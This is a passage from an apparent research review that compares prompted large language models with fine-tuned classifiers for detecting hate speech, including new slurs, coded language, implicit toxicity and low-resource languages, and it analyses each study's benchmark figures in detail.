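Some results for single waves are based on very few tweets. The first quarter of the mask wave has 16, and Tweet-NLP's scores imply that only two were hateful. HateGuard's reported accuracy of 0.99 isn't possible with 16 tweets, since one mistake would give 0.94, so it presumably means a perfect score. The last quarter of the Ukraine wave has 60 tweets, so the 90% accuracy is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. The overall figures are much less uncertain. Vishwamitra and colleagues also ran HateGuard on 1,500 further tweets and then labelled them, finding a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.99.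 But these tweets came from the same hashtag collection, so they don't show how HateGuard would perform on ordinary traffic.

### Had GPT-4 already read about these events?

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the vast majority of the model's pretraining data ends in September 2021, with a small amount of later material. The data therefore probably contained a great deal about the pandemic, including articles explaining pandemic-related slurs, and some material about the Capitol attack. For those waves, the experiment simulates a new harm using a model trained on text written after the harm appeared.

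The invasion of Ukraine came after GPT-4's training cutoff, but the model did no worse on tweets about it than on those about earlier events. With the plain prompt, its accuracy was 87%, equal to its best result on the pandemic tweets. Its lowest accuracy was 83%, on tweets about the Capitol attack. This is the study's best evidence that a prompted model can handle hate about an event absent from its training data.

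It is limited evidence about new words. Russians were a familiar nationality, and much of the abuse that Vishwamitra and colleagues show or collected by hashtag uses familiar words, such as "Nazi" and "terrorist". They also identify the model only as GPT-4, so it could have been a later version with more recent data. Models can also be less up to date than their reported cutoff dates imply. *ViAdminShift* (2026), which tests whether models have learned about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites research showing that this is often the case. In its own tests, some models that had learned about the reform still gave the old answer unless the question mentioned it. If slurs work the same way, a model could have learned the insulting sense of an ordinary word and still read it in the usual one.

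### Hate speech over six years

Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, prompting the language models zero-shot. They report that most models were worse at detecting hate in later posts. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022, although its training data runs to October 2023.

Much of this decline seems to come from the sample. One small model labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. When hateful posts become rarer, F1 on them falls even if the model makes mistakes at the same rate. GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years, while its false alarms rose from about 31% to 36% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5, whose training data ends in September 2021, caught about 94%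 in 2021 and 93% in 2022, but flagged more than 60% of harmless posts in each year. Perspective caught about a third of the hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022. None of the three became noticeably worse at finding hate, but the posts were not chosen for their new vocabulary.

A second experiment, by Di Bonaventura and colleagues, did focus on new words. It used 341 pairs of sentences in which one sentence replaces an ordinary word with a recent coinage of the same meaning, so the label should stay the same. GPT-4o changed its label in 9.4% of the pairs and GPT-3.5 in 14.9%, compared with 2.9% for Perspective, a trained classifier. Perspective also had the highest macro-F1 (0.71, against 0.66 for GPT-4o). These results favour the trained classifier, but the coinages include words like "doomscrolling", and the scores imply that only about 6% of the sentences were hateful. The experiment therefore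 mostly tests whether a new word confuses a detector, rather than whether the detector recognises new slurs.

### New Chinese slurs

The most direct test so far, *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compiles 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but have acquired a toxic use. "Android", for example, can mean a low-status person, in contrast to owners of Apple phones. The test set has 490 toxic sentences and 134 that use a new term harmlessly. Except for SeTox, the models below worked from a prompt alone, without web search.

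| Detector | Toxic sentences detected (%) |
|---|---|
| Baidu's moderation service | 0.0 |
| Perspective API | 5.9 |
| Best of the other moderation services (Alibaba's) | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8 |
| SeTox (Qwen2.5-7B with training and web search) | 92.9 |

The prompted models did far better than the moderation services without flagging everything. Judging from the accuracy figures, GPT-4o wrongly flagged almost none of the harmless sentences and Gemini 3 Flash about four. All the prompted models scored around 92 to 93% on ordinary toxic and harmless sentences, so most of the differences between them come from the new terms. Newer models generally did better, which Cui and colleagues attribute to more recent knowledge, though newer models are often more capable in other ways. Qwen3-Max may have had an advantage because the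 researchers used it to decide which terms were toxic.

Cui and colleagues also checked which terms Qwen2.5-7B had already learned. It detected 71% of the toxic sentences with learned terms and 52% of those with unlearned ones, so missing knowledge reduces detection, but context often makes the meaning clear. One term, "spring mountain philosophy", arose from a television gala in February 2024, four months after the model's cutoff, and mocks people who scheme against the group. The model generated a false meaning for it and got the label wrong.

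SeTox lets the model look up a suspicious term on the web, and it labelled that sentence correctly. Its detection rate on unknown terms was 94%. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,595 examples, many built from the same lexicon, so it isn't zero-shot. The same training without search gave 85%, so training accounts for more of the improvement than search does. Search also works only after people have written about a term online. The researchers counted a term as toxic only if the first page of search results revealed its toxic meaning, which would exclude a slur in its first days.

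### Teenage slang and coded posts

A model can know a term's basic meaning and still miss its harmful uses. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, collected 100 expressions used by children and young teenagers, such as "let him cook", which can be encouragement or mockery. They asked GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 to explain each one and identify possible harms, without giving them examples. The models gave the basic meaning correctly for 58 to 68% of the expressions but recognised the harmful uses for only 32 to 42%. Participants aged 11 to 14 scored 92% on harmful uses, though they had an advantage because young people's interpretations set the standard. Professional moderators scored 38%, about the same as the models, so a platform that relied on either to choose HateGuard's seed tweets could overlook this kind of abuse.

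In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) updated the prompt with general ways of disguising a word rather than a list of new terms. They described 11, such as respelling the word, replacing it with emoji or using numbers for letters. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, written between October 2025 and May 2026. Every prompt included four examples, so the test was not zero-shot.

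The models identified whether a post contained coded language with 79 to 82% accuracy without the descriptions and 83 to 84% with them. Two supervised classifiers reached 68% when tested on posts collected with keywords absent from their training data, but they were simple models based on counts of words or letter sequences, not fine-tuned language models. The descriptions helped GPT-5.4 most with systematic codes, such as "161" for "AFA" (Anti-Fascist Action), where each digit gives a letter's place in the alphabet. Its recall on posts with such codes rose from 0.59 to 0.95, although there were only 63 such posts.

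Unlike a list such as HateGuard's, general descriptions can apply to a code that no moderator has seen yet. But they only help a model find coded language, which isn't necessarily harmful. Firoozfar and colleagues point out that vulnerable people use the same codes to discuss sensitive subjects without a platform hiding their posts.

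## Prompted models against trained classifiers on 36 datasets

The trained classifiers in the HateGuard experiment started without labels for the new kinds of hate, but established datasets provide thousands of labels, so prompting faces stronger competition there. Edman and colleagues fine-tuned one small language model on the 36 English datasets they had merged and compared it with GPT-5 mini, which was given only a prompt. They then repeated the training without the dataset they were testing on, to see how much of what a model learns from known harms carries over to unfamiliar ones.

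### One small model and 17 tasks

Earlier collections of this kind reduced every label to two classes, roughly hateful and harmless. Edman and colleagues kept the original labels and turned each dataset into questions with short answers. A typical prompt contains a post and asks whether it is, for example, hateful, and the model answers "yes" or "no". If the dataset also sorts hateful posts into categories, a second question gives a lettered list of options. The collection has about 650,000 training examples and 61 tasks. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, took about a day on one graphics processor. The resulting model, HIPPO, answers prompts, but it is a supervised classifier because it was trained on labelled posts.

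Nine of the datasets supplied test posts for 17 tasks. Most scores are macro-F1, shown here on a scale of 0 to 100. HIPPO averaged 70.3. Copies of Qwen3-4B, each trained on only one of the nine datasets, averaged 68.0, and the best systems in earlier papers averaged 68.5. GPT-5 mini averaged 55.3 but beat HIPPO on three tasks.

HIPPO's lead over the earlier systems comes from three tasks, on which it is 18 to 31 points ahead. On the other 14, the earlier systems average 71.3 and HIPPO 68.6. Those three tasks are among the few that Edman and colleagues scored with something other than a plain macro-F1, so the earlier papers may have calculated their scores differently. But many of the earlier systems combine several models tuned for a single task, so HIPPO does well to come close with one small model. A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 71.7. One with 0.6 billion averaged 29.4, partly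 because it often failed to answer "yes" or "no".

### Where the prompted model falls behind

The gap between HIPPO and GPT-5 mini depends on the type of task. Five of the 17 tasks consist of one broad yes/no question, such as whether a post is offensive, sexist or hateful. Ten require finer distinctions, for example between kinds of sexism. In the other two, the model has to rewrite a toxic post politely or mark the toxic words in it. The table gives the average for each type.

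| Type of task | Number of tasks | HIPPO | Trained on one dataset | Best earlier systems | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad yes/no question | 5 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 80.3 | 74.6 |
| Finer distinctions | 10 | 67.4 | 64.3 | 61.8 | 50.5 |
| Rewriting or marking text | 2 | 64.6 | 64.2 | 72.5 | 30.6 |

On the broad questions, GPT-5 mini is less than 4 points behind HIPPO. Most of its deficit comes from tasks that use a dataset's own categories. The prompts named these categories without defining them, because many of the datasets don't supply definitions, so the model had to infer what they meant. Edman and colleagues also say they didn't optimise the prompts and tried only the default level of reasoning, so a better prompt could well have raised the score.

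The largest gaps fit this explanation. HateXplain has three classes, and datasets draw the border between "hateful" and "offensive" in different places. HIPPO scored 69.5 on it and GPT-5 mini 40.8. Another task sorts sexist posts into categories such as "derogation" and "animosity", which few people could tell apart from the names alone. On that task, HIPPO scored 71.2 and GPT-5 mini 41.9.

GPT-5 mini outscored HIPPO, 66.8 to 56.8, on the first task of HatEval, which asks whether a tweet is hateful towards women or immigrants. Training seems to help little on this dataset. The copy of Qwen3-4B trained only on HatEval's 8,992 training tweets scored 55.7, slightly worse than the 58.1 it got with no fine-tuning. The training and test tweets presumably differ in some important way.

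Prompted models have improved greatly since the GPT-2 experiments. Wang and Chang's best score on the Civility tweets was 0.57. OffensEval uses almost the same training tweets with a newer test set, and on its broad question GPT-5 mini scored 89.7 and HIPPO scored 92.8.

### Leaving the tested dataset out

HIPPO was trained on thousands of labelled posts from each dataset. Someone trying to detect a new harm has no such posts, though they can use existing datasets about other harms. To simulate this situation, Edman and colleagues trained nine more models, each without the training posts of one test dataset. The table compares them with Qwen3-4B before any fine-tuning, the full HIPPO, and GPT-5 mini.

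| Task | Qwen3-4B, zero-shot | Trained on the other datasets | Trained on all datasets (HIPPO) | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogynous or not (AMI) | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 | 70.9 |
| Offensive or not (OffensEval) | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 89.7 |
| Hateful, offensive or normal (HateXplain) | 46.8 | 60.1 | 69.5 | 40.8 |
| Kinds of sexism (EDOS, task B) | 37.9 | 43.4 | 71.2 | 41.9 |
| Finer kinds of sexism (EDOS, task C) | 20.2 | 27.6 | 51.8 | 41.0 |
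| Hateful or not (HatEval, task A) | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 66.8 |
| Details of hateful tweets (HatEval, task B) | 33.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 | 35.0 |
| Targeted or not (OffensEval, task B) | 72.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 67.1 |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 | 55.3 |

Training on all the datasets raised the average score by 19.9 points, while training on all except the one being tested raised it by 6.0. So about 30% of the benefit carried over to an unfamiliar dataset, and the rest depended on having labels from that dataset. Scores rose on 11 tasks and fell on six.

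More of the benefit of fine-tuning carried over between datasets on the broad questions, where the average score was 67.4 with no fine-tuning, 73.2 after fine-tuning on the other datasets and 78.2 after fine-tuning on all of them. The clearest success was misogyny. The other datasets contain plenty of abuse of women, and training on them gave most of the improvement that the dataset's own labels gave.

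The two tasks on kinds of sexism are the closest to a new category of harm, because no other dataset has an equivalent task. Training on the other datasets added 5.5 and 7.4 points. Training on each task's own labels then added another 27.8 and 24.2 points.

The fairest comparison for GPT-5 mini is with the models trained on the other datasets, since neither they nor GPT-5 mini were deliberately trained on the dataset being tested. Those models average 56.4 and GPT-5 mini averages 55.3, so nearly all of HIPPO's 15-point lead depends on labels from the same source as the test posts. GPT-5 mini is probably much larger than Qwen3-4B, so the methods aren't compared on equal terms. At the same size, training on other datasets did help, by 6 points. But for someone without labels for a new harm, fine-tuning a small model on old datasets would have worked about as well as prompting a stronger one.

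Edman and colleagues tested adding a few labelled examples to the prompt for Qwen3-4B, but no version they tried performed as well as the zero-shot prompt.

### Learning a dataset's habits

Three of the datasets have labels for whether an abusive post is "targeted", and on all three, training on the other datasets made the model worse. The annotators had followed different rules, and a model that has learned one rule will give wrong answers with high confidence under another. In HatEval, a tweet is targeted only if it attacks an individual, while in HASOC, attacks on groups also count. As a result, about half of HatEval's training examples are targeted, compared with 85% or more in HASOC and OffensEval.

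HatEval's second task shows how much a model can gain from learning such a rule. The task combines the question about targets with another yes/no question. Qwen3-4B scored 33.3 without fine-tuning, roughly what it would get on a balanced set by giving every tweet the same answer. After fine-tuning on HatEval's own labels, it scored 80.0. This 47-point gain is real if the aim is to apply HatEval's rules, but it can't reflect a better ability to recognize hate in general, because the fine-tuned model did worse than the original on the equivalent questions in HASOC and OffensEval. The prompts don't say which dataset a post comes from. HIPPO presumably infers the dataset from the post's topic and style, then applies that dataset's rule.

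A person could explain HatEval's rule to a prompted model in one sentence. The comparison therefore understates how well prompting can work for a platform with written rules, but it accurately shows what happens when the user supplies only a category name. Edman and colleagues considered adding definitions to HIPPO's training prompts, but expected the model to use each fixed definition to identify the dataset. They suggest paraphrasing the definitions to prevent this.

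### Ten questions and a decision tree

One way to limit how much a classifier learns about a dataset's habits is to keep it from seeing the posts. Girón, Miralles and colleagues do this in their checklist method. A language model answers ten yes/no questions about each post, and the classifier sees only the ten answers. The questions come from definitions of hate speech by five organisations, including the United Nations, and five social media platforms. They ask whether the text

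- targets someone for a protected characteristic;
- is hostile or derogatory;
- contains a slur;
- dehumanises the group;
- blames the group for society's problems;
- calls for discrimination or exclusion;
- threatens harm or wishes for it;
- encourages violence;
- expresses the writer's own view, as opposed to a quotation or satire;
- would make a reasonable member of the group feel attacked.

The program puts each question to the model in a separate prompt that doesn't include its other answers, whereas in HateGuard each answer feeds into the next. If the model refuses or gives an unusable reply, the program compares the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", much as Schick and colleagues did with GPT-2.

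A decision tree then checks the answers one at a time. In a tree that Girón and colleagues trained on the answers of Mistral 24B, an open model with 24 billion parameters, the first question is whether the post contains a slur. For a post that called women worthless, the model's answers gave the path "slur: yes", "writer's own view: yes", "threat: no", "dehumanising: yes" and "blame: no". About 60% of the training posts that reached the same point were labelled "hateful", so the tree assigned that label. Across all the trees, the questions about dehumanisation, threats and slurs were the most useful. The question about a protected target had little influence, probably because a post that dehumanises a group must also have a target.

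The method isn't zero-shot, because each question comes with a few worked examples and the tree needs labelled posts. With only ten yes/no inputs, though, the tree can learn things like how a dataset weighs slurs against threats, but not that a particular name or topic tends to go with a label.

### In-domain and out-of-domain results

Girón and colleagues trained on three datasets and tested on five. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so setting one that flags too many or too few posts doesn't lower a model's result.

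The table gives results for BERT and Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each out-of-domain figure is the average over the other four datasets. The zero-shot model was not trained on any of the datasets, so its two figures are its scores on the same test posts.

| Training dataset | Method | In-domain AUC | Out-of-domain AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.869 | 0.742 |
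| | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.908 | 0.890 |
| | Mistral 7B, checklist | 0.838 | 0.885 |
| | Mistral 7B, zero-shot | 0.696 | 0.777 |
| HateXplain | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.866 | 0.688 |
| | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.925 | 0.862 |
| | Mistral 7B, checklist | 0.826 | 0.885 |
| | Mistral 7B, zero-shot | 0.621 | 0.796 |
| Stormfront | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.845 | 0.665 |
| | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.945 | 0.796 |
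| | Mistral 7B, checklist | 0.888 | 0.854 |
| | Mistral 7B, zero-shot | 0.800 | 0.751 |

BERT easily beats the zero-shot model in-domain but loses to it out-of-domain in all three cases. The out-of-domain result matters for rare harms because a new harm is out-of-domain by definition. BERT's loss is partly due to HateCheck, the English original of the suite that Röttger and colleagues used, which has many artificial sentences designed to catch detectors that rely on individual words. Without HateCheck, the BERT model trained on Measuring Hate Speech would slightly beat the zero-shot model, 0.768 to 0.758, but BERT would still lose in the other two cases.

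The choice of model matters more than the choice between training and prompting. Fine-tuned Mistral 7B beats zero-shot Mistral 7B by 0.045 to 0.113 on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets, so a trained classifier can generalise well if it starts from a strong language model. Many studies in which prompting does better compare a large language model with a fine-tuned BERT, so part of the difference is due to the model rather than the method.

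The checklist did much better than plain zero-shot prompting. With Mistral 24B, for instance, the average AUC over the five datasets rose from 0.77 to 0.88 when the tree was trained on other datasets. Among the seven models with at least 3 billion parameters, the checklist scored higher in 34 of 35 comparisons. But the checklist method also included explanations, worked examples and a trained tree, while the plain prompt just asked whether the post was hate speech, so we can't tell how much the ten questions contributed by themselves.

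The case for the checklist over fine-tuning is weaker than Girón and colleagues suggest. The checklist usually wins on the relative score they emphasise, which is the AUC on another dataset divided by the in-domain AUC, but a method can get a high ratio by doing poorly in-domain. On the out-of-domain average itself, fine-tuning was ahead in 16 of 24 comparisons across eight language models and three training datasets. Fine-tuning won all eight comparisons with Measuring Hate Speech, the largest and most varied of the three. The checklist won eight of the 16 with the narrower datasets, so it seems most useful when the available labels come from an unrepresentative source. It is also slow, because every post requires ten answers. On one graphics card, Mistral 7B took about 0.6 seconds per post.

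### Why fine-tuned models do worse on other datasets

Fine-tuned models learn shortcuts, many of which work only on the training dataset. If the dataset's builders collected posts by keyword or from one forum, certain words and topics predict the label much better there than elsewhere. Girón and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuned models focus on a small set of words associated with hate, even when those words don't determine whether a post is hateful. The model then makes mistakes on datasets where hateful posts use different words or harmless posts use the same ones.

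Mistral 24B fine-tuned on HateXplain is an extreme case. Its AUC was 0.924 in-domain but 0.524 on HateCheck, which is close to guessing. With the checklist, the same language model and training dataset gave 0.947 on HateCheck. The fine-tuning may have gone wrong, since the other seven language models scored between 0.77 and 0.95 on HateCheck after the same training. BERT scored 0.600.

The training labels also include mistakes, and a flexible model can learn them. Girón and colleagues describe a post in Measuring Hate Speech that combines a racial slur with a demeaning stereotype but is labelled "harmless". They also found a song lyric labelled as hateful although the poster was apparently just quoting it. The checklist's answers differed from both labels, so it lost points on the in-domain test for answers that many readers would consider right.

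The researchers picked these few examples, which show why in-domain scores favour trained classifiers but not how common such errors are. The test labels come from the same annotators, instructions and habits as the training labels, so a classifier that has learned the annotators' mistakes scores higher when it repeats them. A prompted model isn't trained on those labels, so it can't learn the mistakes from them.

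### Test posts in the pretraining data

Prompted models may also have an unfair advantage. Most of these datasets have been public for years, so a language model may have read the test posts during pretraining. Edman and colleagues consider it highly likely that models have seen the text of the posts, because most come from public social media. It is harder to establish whether a model has seen the text together with its label, which would be a more serious problem because the model could recall the answer.

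*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, a 2026 paper on the general problem, reports experiments that deliberately added test data to models' pretraining text. The models memorised some of it and scored higher as a result, and the effect grew with model size and the number of copies of the test data. Outsiders can rarely check whether a commercial model was trained on test data. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), companies don't disclose the training data of closed models, and attempts to infer it from a model's probabilities often give only weak signals.

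Contamination can't easily explain the main results on the 17 tasks. The zero-shot, partly trained and fully trained versions of Qwen3-4B all started from the same model, so they share the same pretraining data. GPT-5 mini may have been trained on more text, but a model that had memorised HateXplain's labels would have scored well above 40.8. Contamination is a greater concern in the comparison between BERT and Mistral 7B. BERT is older than HateCheck, which dates from 2021, so its pretraining data can't include those test cases. Mistral 7B came out later and its training data may include them, which could account for some of its advantage on unfamiliar datasets.

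### Newer models and newer posts

GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the 17-task comparison with a leading model of late 2026. The most recent test of prompted models is in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (November 2026), a study of toxic posts in online opposition to AI. The study gave eight language models a definition of toxicity and rules for borderline cases, then compared their answers with human labels. GPT-5.4 mini had a kappa of 0.72 and did best on every measure except recall, ahead of GPT-5 mini.

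That is encouraging for a subject with no established training dataset, and it suggests the GPT-5 mini results are already somewhat out of date. But the study didn't include a supervised classifier. Its only other detectors were two simple systems that assign each post to the label with the most similar definition.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.1 with existing supervised classifiers on tweets that represent a full day on Twitter, in eight languages. For each language, it uses the best of several classifiers, including Perspective. None of the detectors had been trained on this collection. Neither GPT-5.1 nor the supervised classifiers combined high precision with high recall. GPT-5.1 found a large share of the hateful tweets, but most of the tweets it flagged weren't hateful.

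Many of the supervised models' false alarms were crude or aggressive tweets that didn't attack a protected group. Research datasets contain far fewer of these relative to hate, so a detector can score well on them without accurately telling the two apart. The supervised models had one practical advantage, which was that they gave every tweet a score. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2%, so moderators could start there. Tonneau and colleagues had GPT-5.1 give only yes/no labels, which can't be used to rank tweets this way, but a model whose probabilities are available could provide a ranking.

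### Implicit toxicity

None of the 17 tasks measures implicit toxicity separately. In Lee and colleagues' 2024 tests, a fine-tuned classifier detected implicit hate much better than zero-shot prompting did. Studies from 2026 find that implicit toxicity is still difficult for both approaches, and that how difficult it is depends on what a reader has to know or infer.

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, divide implicit hate into three kinds. "Shallow" posts contain no slur but are easy to recognise, such as one telling Black people to return to the cotton fields. "Targeted" posts require readers to know about an event or group. For example, they read "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea" as a reference to enslaved people thrown overboard from ships. "Context-dependent" posts, such as praise for a woman's "brave" choice of clothes, can be hostile sarcasm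 or sincere, depending on the situation.

A language model has a clear advantage over BERT only on the second kind, where it may know the event. On the third, the post lacks the necessary information, and neither better training nor a better prompt can fully make up for that. Metaphor is also a problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4o often misread hate expressed through metaphors.

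On two English and two Chinese datasets, Wang, Tao and colleagues found that Llama 3 and GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt did worse than methods that first had a language model explain the post or argue about its meaning. The prompts included five labelled examples, so even the ordinary ones weren't zero-shot. Their own system treats three kinds of post differently, using a small trained model for shallow posts and help from GPT-4 or DeepSeek-V3 for the other two. It was competitive with the best alternatives on all four datasets. However, for targeted posts it also trains on the test posts, using labels it has guessed, which gives it an advantage over a detector that has to judge each post as it arrives.

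In *SoftHateBench* (2026), Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz tested hostility presented as a reasonable argument. They started from openly hateful posts and extracted each one's conclusion, for example that a town should expel a certain group. A program worked backwards from this conclusion to two statements that lead readers to it without stating it. The first is a value most people share, for example that groups that increase crime harm the community. The second is the claim that the group increases crime. The collection has 4,745 such texts about 28 groups.

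Fine-tuned classifiers, general language models and moderation models all did worse on these texts than on openly hateful ones. Detection improved considerably when Su and colleagues also supplied the unstated steps of the argument. This suggests the models often fail to draw the conclusion themselves, though adding the steps also makes the text more openly hostile and easier to flag.

The texts are harder to detect than ordinary implicit hate by design. The program kept only those that passed an automatic safety filter, so it had already discarded those a similar detector would catch. Whether a detector should flag them is also debatable. Su and colleagues describe the texts as complying with platform policies on the surface, and a moderator who removed every claim that some group raises crime would also remove some honest arguments about policy. A model that does not flag such a text may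 have missed the hostility, or it may have detected it but applied a narrower definition of hate.

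## Languages with few labelled examples

Most languages have no hate speech dataset for training a supervised classifier, but a large multilingual model will at least answer questions about posts in those languages. In *Respectful or Toxic?*, Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023) called prompting a promising alternative for under-resourced languages, though this overstates their results.

Researchers first added "This text is" to each post and compared how likely a language model was to complete the sentence with a harmless word or a harmful one. Of 25 word pairs, "respectful" and "toxic" did best across eight English datasets. They then prompted two instruction-tuned models, mT0 and FLAN-T5, to classify posts as respectful or toxic. FLAN-T5 averaged a macro-F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for RoBERTa models fine-tuned on each dataset, and it beat RoBERTa on three of the eight. But FLAN-T5's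 instruction tuning had included toxicity detection, so this wasn't strictly a zero-shot test.

In the other two languages that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested, the fine-tuned model clearly outperformed FLAN-T5. It scored 0.75 in Spanish, compared with 0.63 for FLAN-T5, and 0.80 in Italian, compared with 0.57. The researchers call the Spanish scores comparable, which understates the gap.

### Eight languages and 14 prompts

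Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* They tested four open instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 14 zero-shot prompts. In the simplest prompt, they ask whether a comment is hateful. In others, they add a definition, list steps to follow, assign the model the role of a moderator or tell it to consider the culture of the language's speakers. Their few-shot prompts include up to five hateful and five harmless examples from the training data.

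The trained models used for comparison were XLM-T and mDeBERTa, two multilingual models related to BERT. Their training sets ranged from about 1,850 posts (Arabic) to 35,000 (Turkish). The table gives the macro-F1 of the better of the two trained models and of the best prompt. The last two columns are for functional tests, which consist of short made-up sentences.

| Language | Real posts: trained | Real posts: zero-shot | Real posts: few-shot | Functional tests: trained | Functional tests: zero-shot |
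|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Portuguese | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Hindi | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Arabic | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| French | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Italian | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Turkish | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.82 | – | – |

On real posts, the trained classifiers beat zero-shot prompting in five languages and did about as well in Portuguese and Arabic. In French, prompting did better, but both methods did badly. Only 11% of the French tweets are hateful, so a classifier that never predicted hate would score 0.47. Adding examples to the prompt helped a lot in German and somewhat in Spanish, Italian and Turkish.

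The zero-shot scores are optimistic, because Ghorbanpour and colleagues tried many combinations of model and prompt and report the one that scored best on the test posts. Across the seven languages with full results, Qwen averaged 0.49 with the simplest question and 0.63 with the best prompt for each language. The best prompt would be hard to guess in advance. For Qwen, a prompt asking whether the post entails the statement that it contains hate speech was the best of the 14 in Arabic and French but the worst in Spanish, where it scored 0.19.

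### What functional tests measure

The functional tests come from HateCheck and its multilingual version. Each test case checks one ability, such as recognising implicit hate, handling negation or not flagging a harmless use of a slur. For example, a detector that flags both "I hate immigrants" and "Nobody should hate immigrants" is probably reacting to single words. An ordinary dataset might contain too few such pairs to reveal the problem. The multilingual version covers seven target groups in each of ten languages.

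Prompting scored higher in all seven languages tested, by 12 to 58 points. Ghorbanpour and colleagues conclude that large language models generalise better, which is probably true, but the gap overstates their advantage.

About 70% of the test cases are hateful, so a classifier that never predicts hate scores 0.23. The trained Hindi, Arabic and French classifiers scored 0.25 to 0.27, which means they flagged almost nothing. Only 11 to 23% of the examples in their training sets were hateful, and at least two of the sets covered a narrow range of topics. The Hindi tweets came from trending hashtags about Covid and Indian politics, and the Arabic ones from keywords about conflict between Islamic sects. Röttger and colleagues had found the same problem when they trained XLM-T on these Hindi and Arabic datasets.

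A partial remedy is to train XLM-T first on 20,000 English texts that people wrote to fool hate speech detectors, then on just 20 posts in the target language. On the functional tests, this model scored 0.83 in Spanish, 0.76 in Portuguese and 0.79 in Italian, not far behind the best zero-shot prompts. It was further behind in Hindi (0.57) and Arabic (0.60). Much of prompting's lead therefore comes from the narrow data used to train the other classifiers. The English texts may have helped partly because they resemble the test cases, which people also wrote to be difficult.

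A high score on functional tests is also weak evidence that a prompt will work well on real posts. In Spanish, the best zero-shot prompt scored 0.86 on the functional tests and 0.65 on real tweets. The tests use made-up sentences that are short and clear, with few of the misspellings, running jokes and references to local politics that make real posts hard to judge.

### How many labels does training need?

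Ghorbanpour and colleagues also trained XLM-T on samples of 10 to 2,000 labelled posts to see when it would overtake prompting. This took 100 to 200 posts in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German. In Portuguese, Arabic, French and Italian, the best prompt still matched or beat XLM-T at 2,000 posts.

Röttger's team had published exact scores for XLM-T on five of the same datasets. In the table, "English first" means they trained the model on 20,000 English posts, from whichever of three datasets worked best, before training it on the target language. The two studies drew different test samples, so differences of a point or two mean little.

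| Language | Best zero-shot prompt | 20 labels | 200 labels | 2,000 labels | English first, 20 labels | English first, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Portuguese | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Hindi | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Arabic | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Italian | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

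In Spanish, XLM-T scored 0.60 with 100 labels and 0.70 with 200, so by linear interpolation it would match prompting's 0.65 at about 150. When it was trained on English first, 20 Spanish labels were enough. In Hindi, training on English first and then on 10 Hindi labels gave 0.55, slightly above the best prompt. A team that compares prompting only with a classifier that had no English training will therefore overestimate how many labels a classifier needs to match it.

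The results for the languages where prompting remained competitive up to 2,000 labels also need careful interpretation. In Arabic, XLM-T had almost stopped improving by 200 labels, so the two methods were close from then on, and a model pretrained specifically for Arabic reached 0.72 with 1,000. In Italian, only few-shot prompting matched XLM-T at 2,000 labels, and XLM-T passed the best zero-shot score somewhere between 500 and 1,000. Portuguese is the best case for prompting, since XLM-T needed about 2,000 labels to match it, even when trained on English first.

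A moderation team can't apply these numbers directly, because the labelled posts came from datasets with far more hate than ordinary traffic. A random 200 of the Spanish tweets would include about 83 hateful ones and 200 of the Hindi tweets about 25, while 200 posts from ordinary traffic might include one or two. The small number of hateful Hindi examples may be why XLM-T learned nothing useful from 200 Hindi labels.

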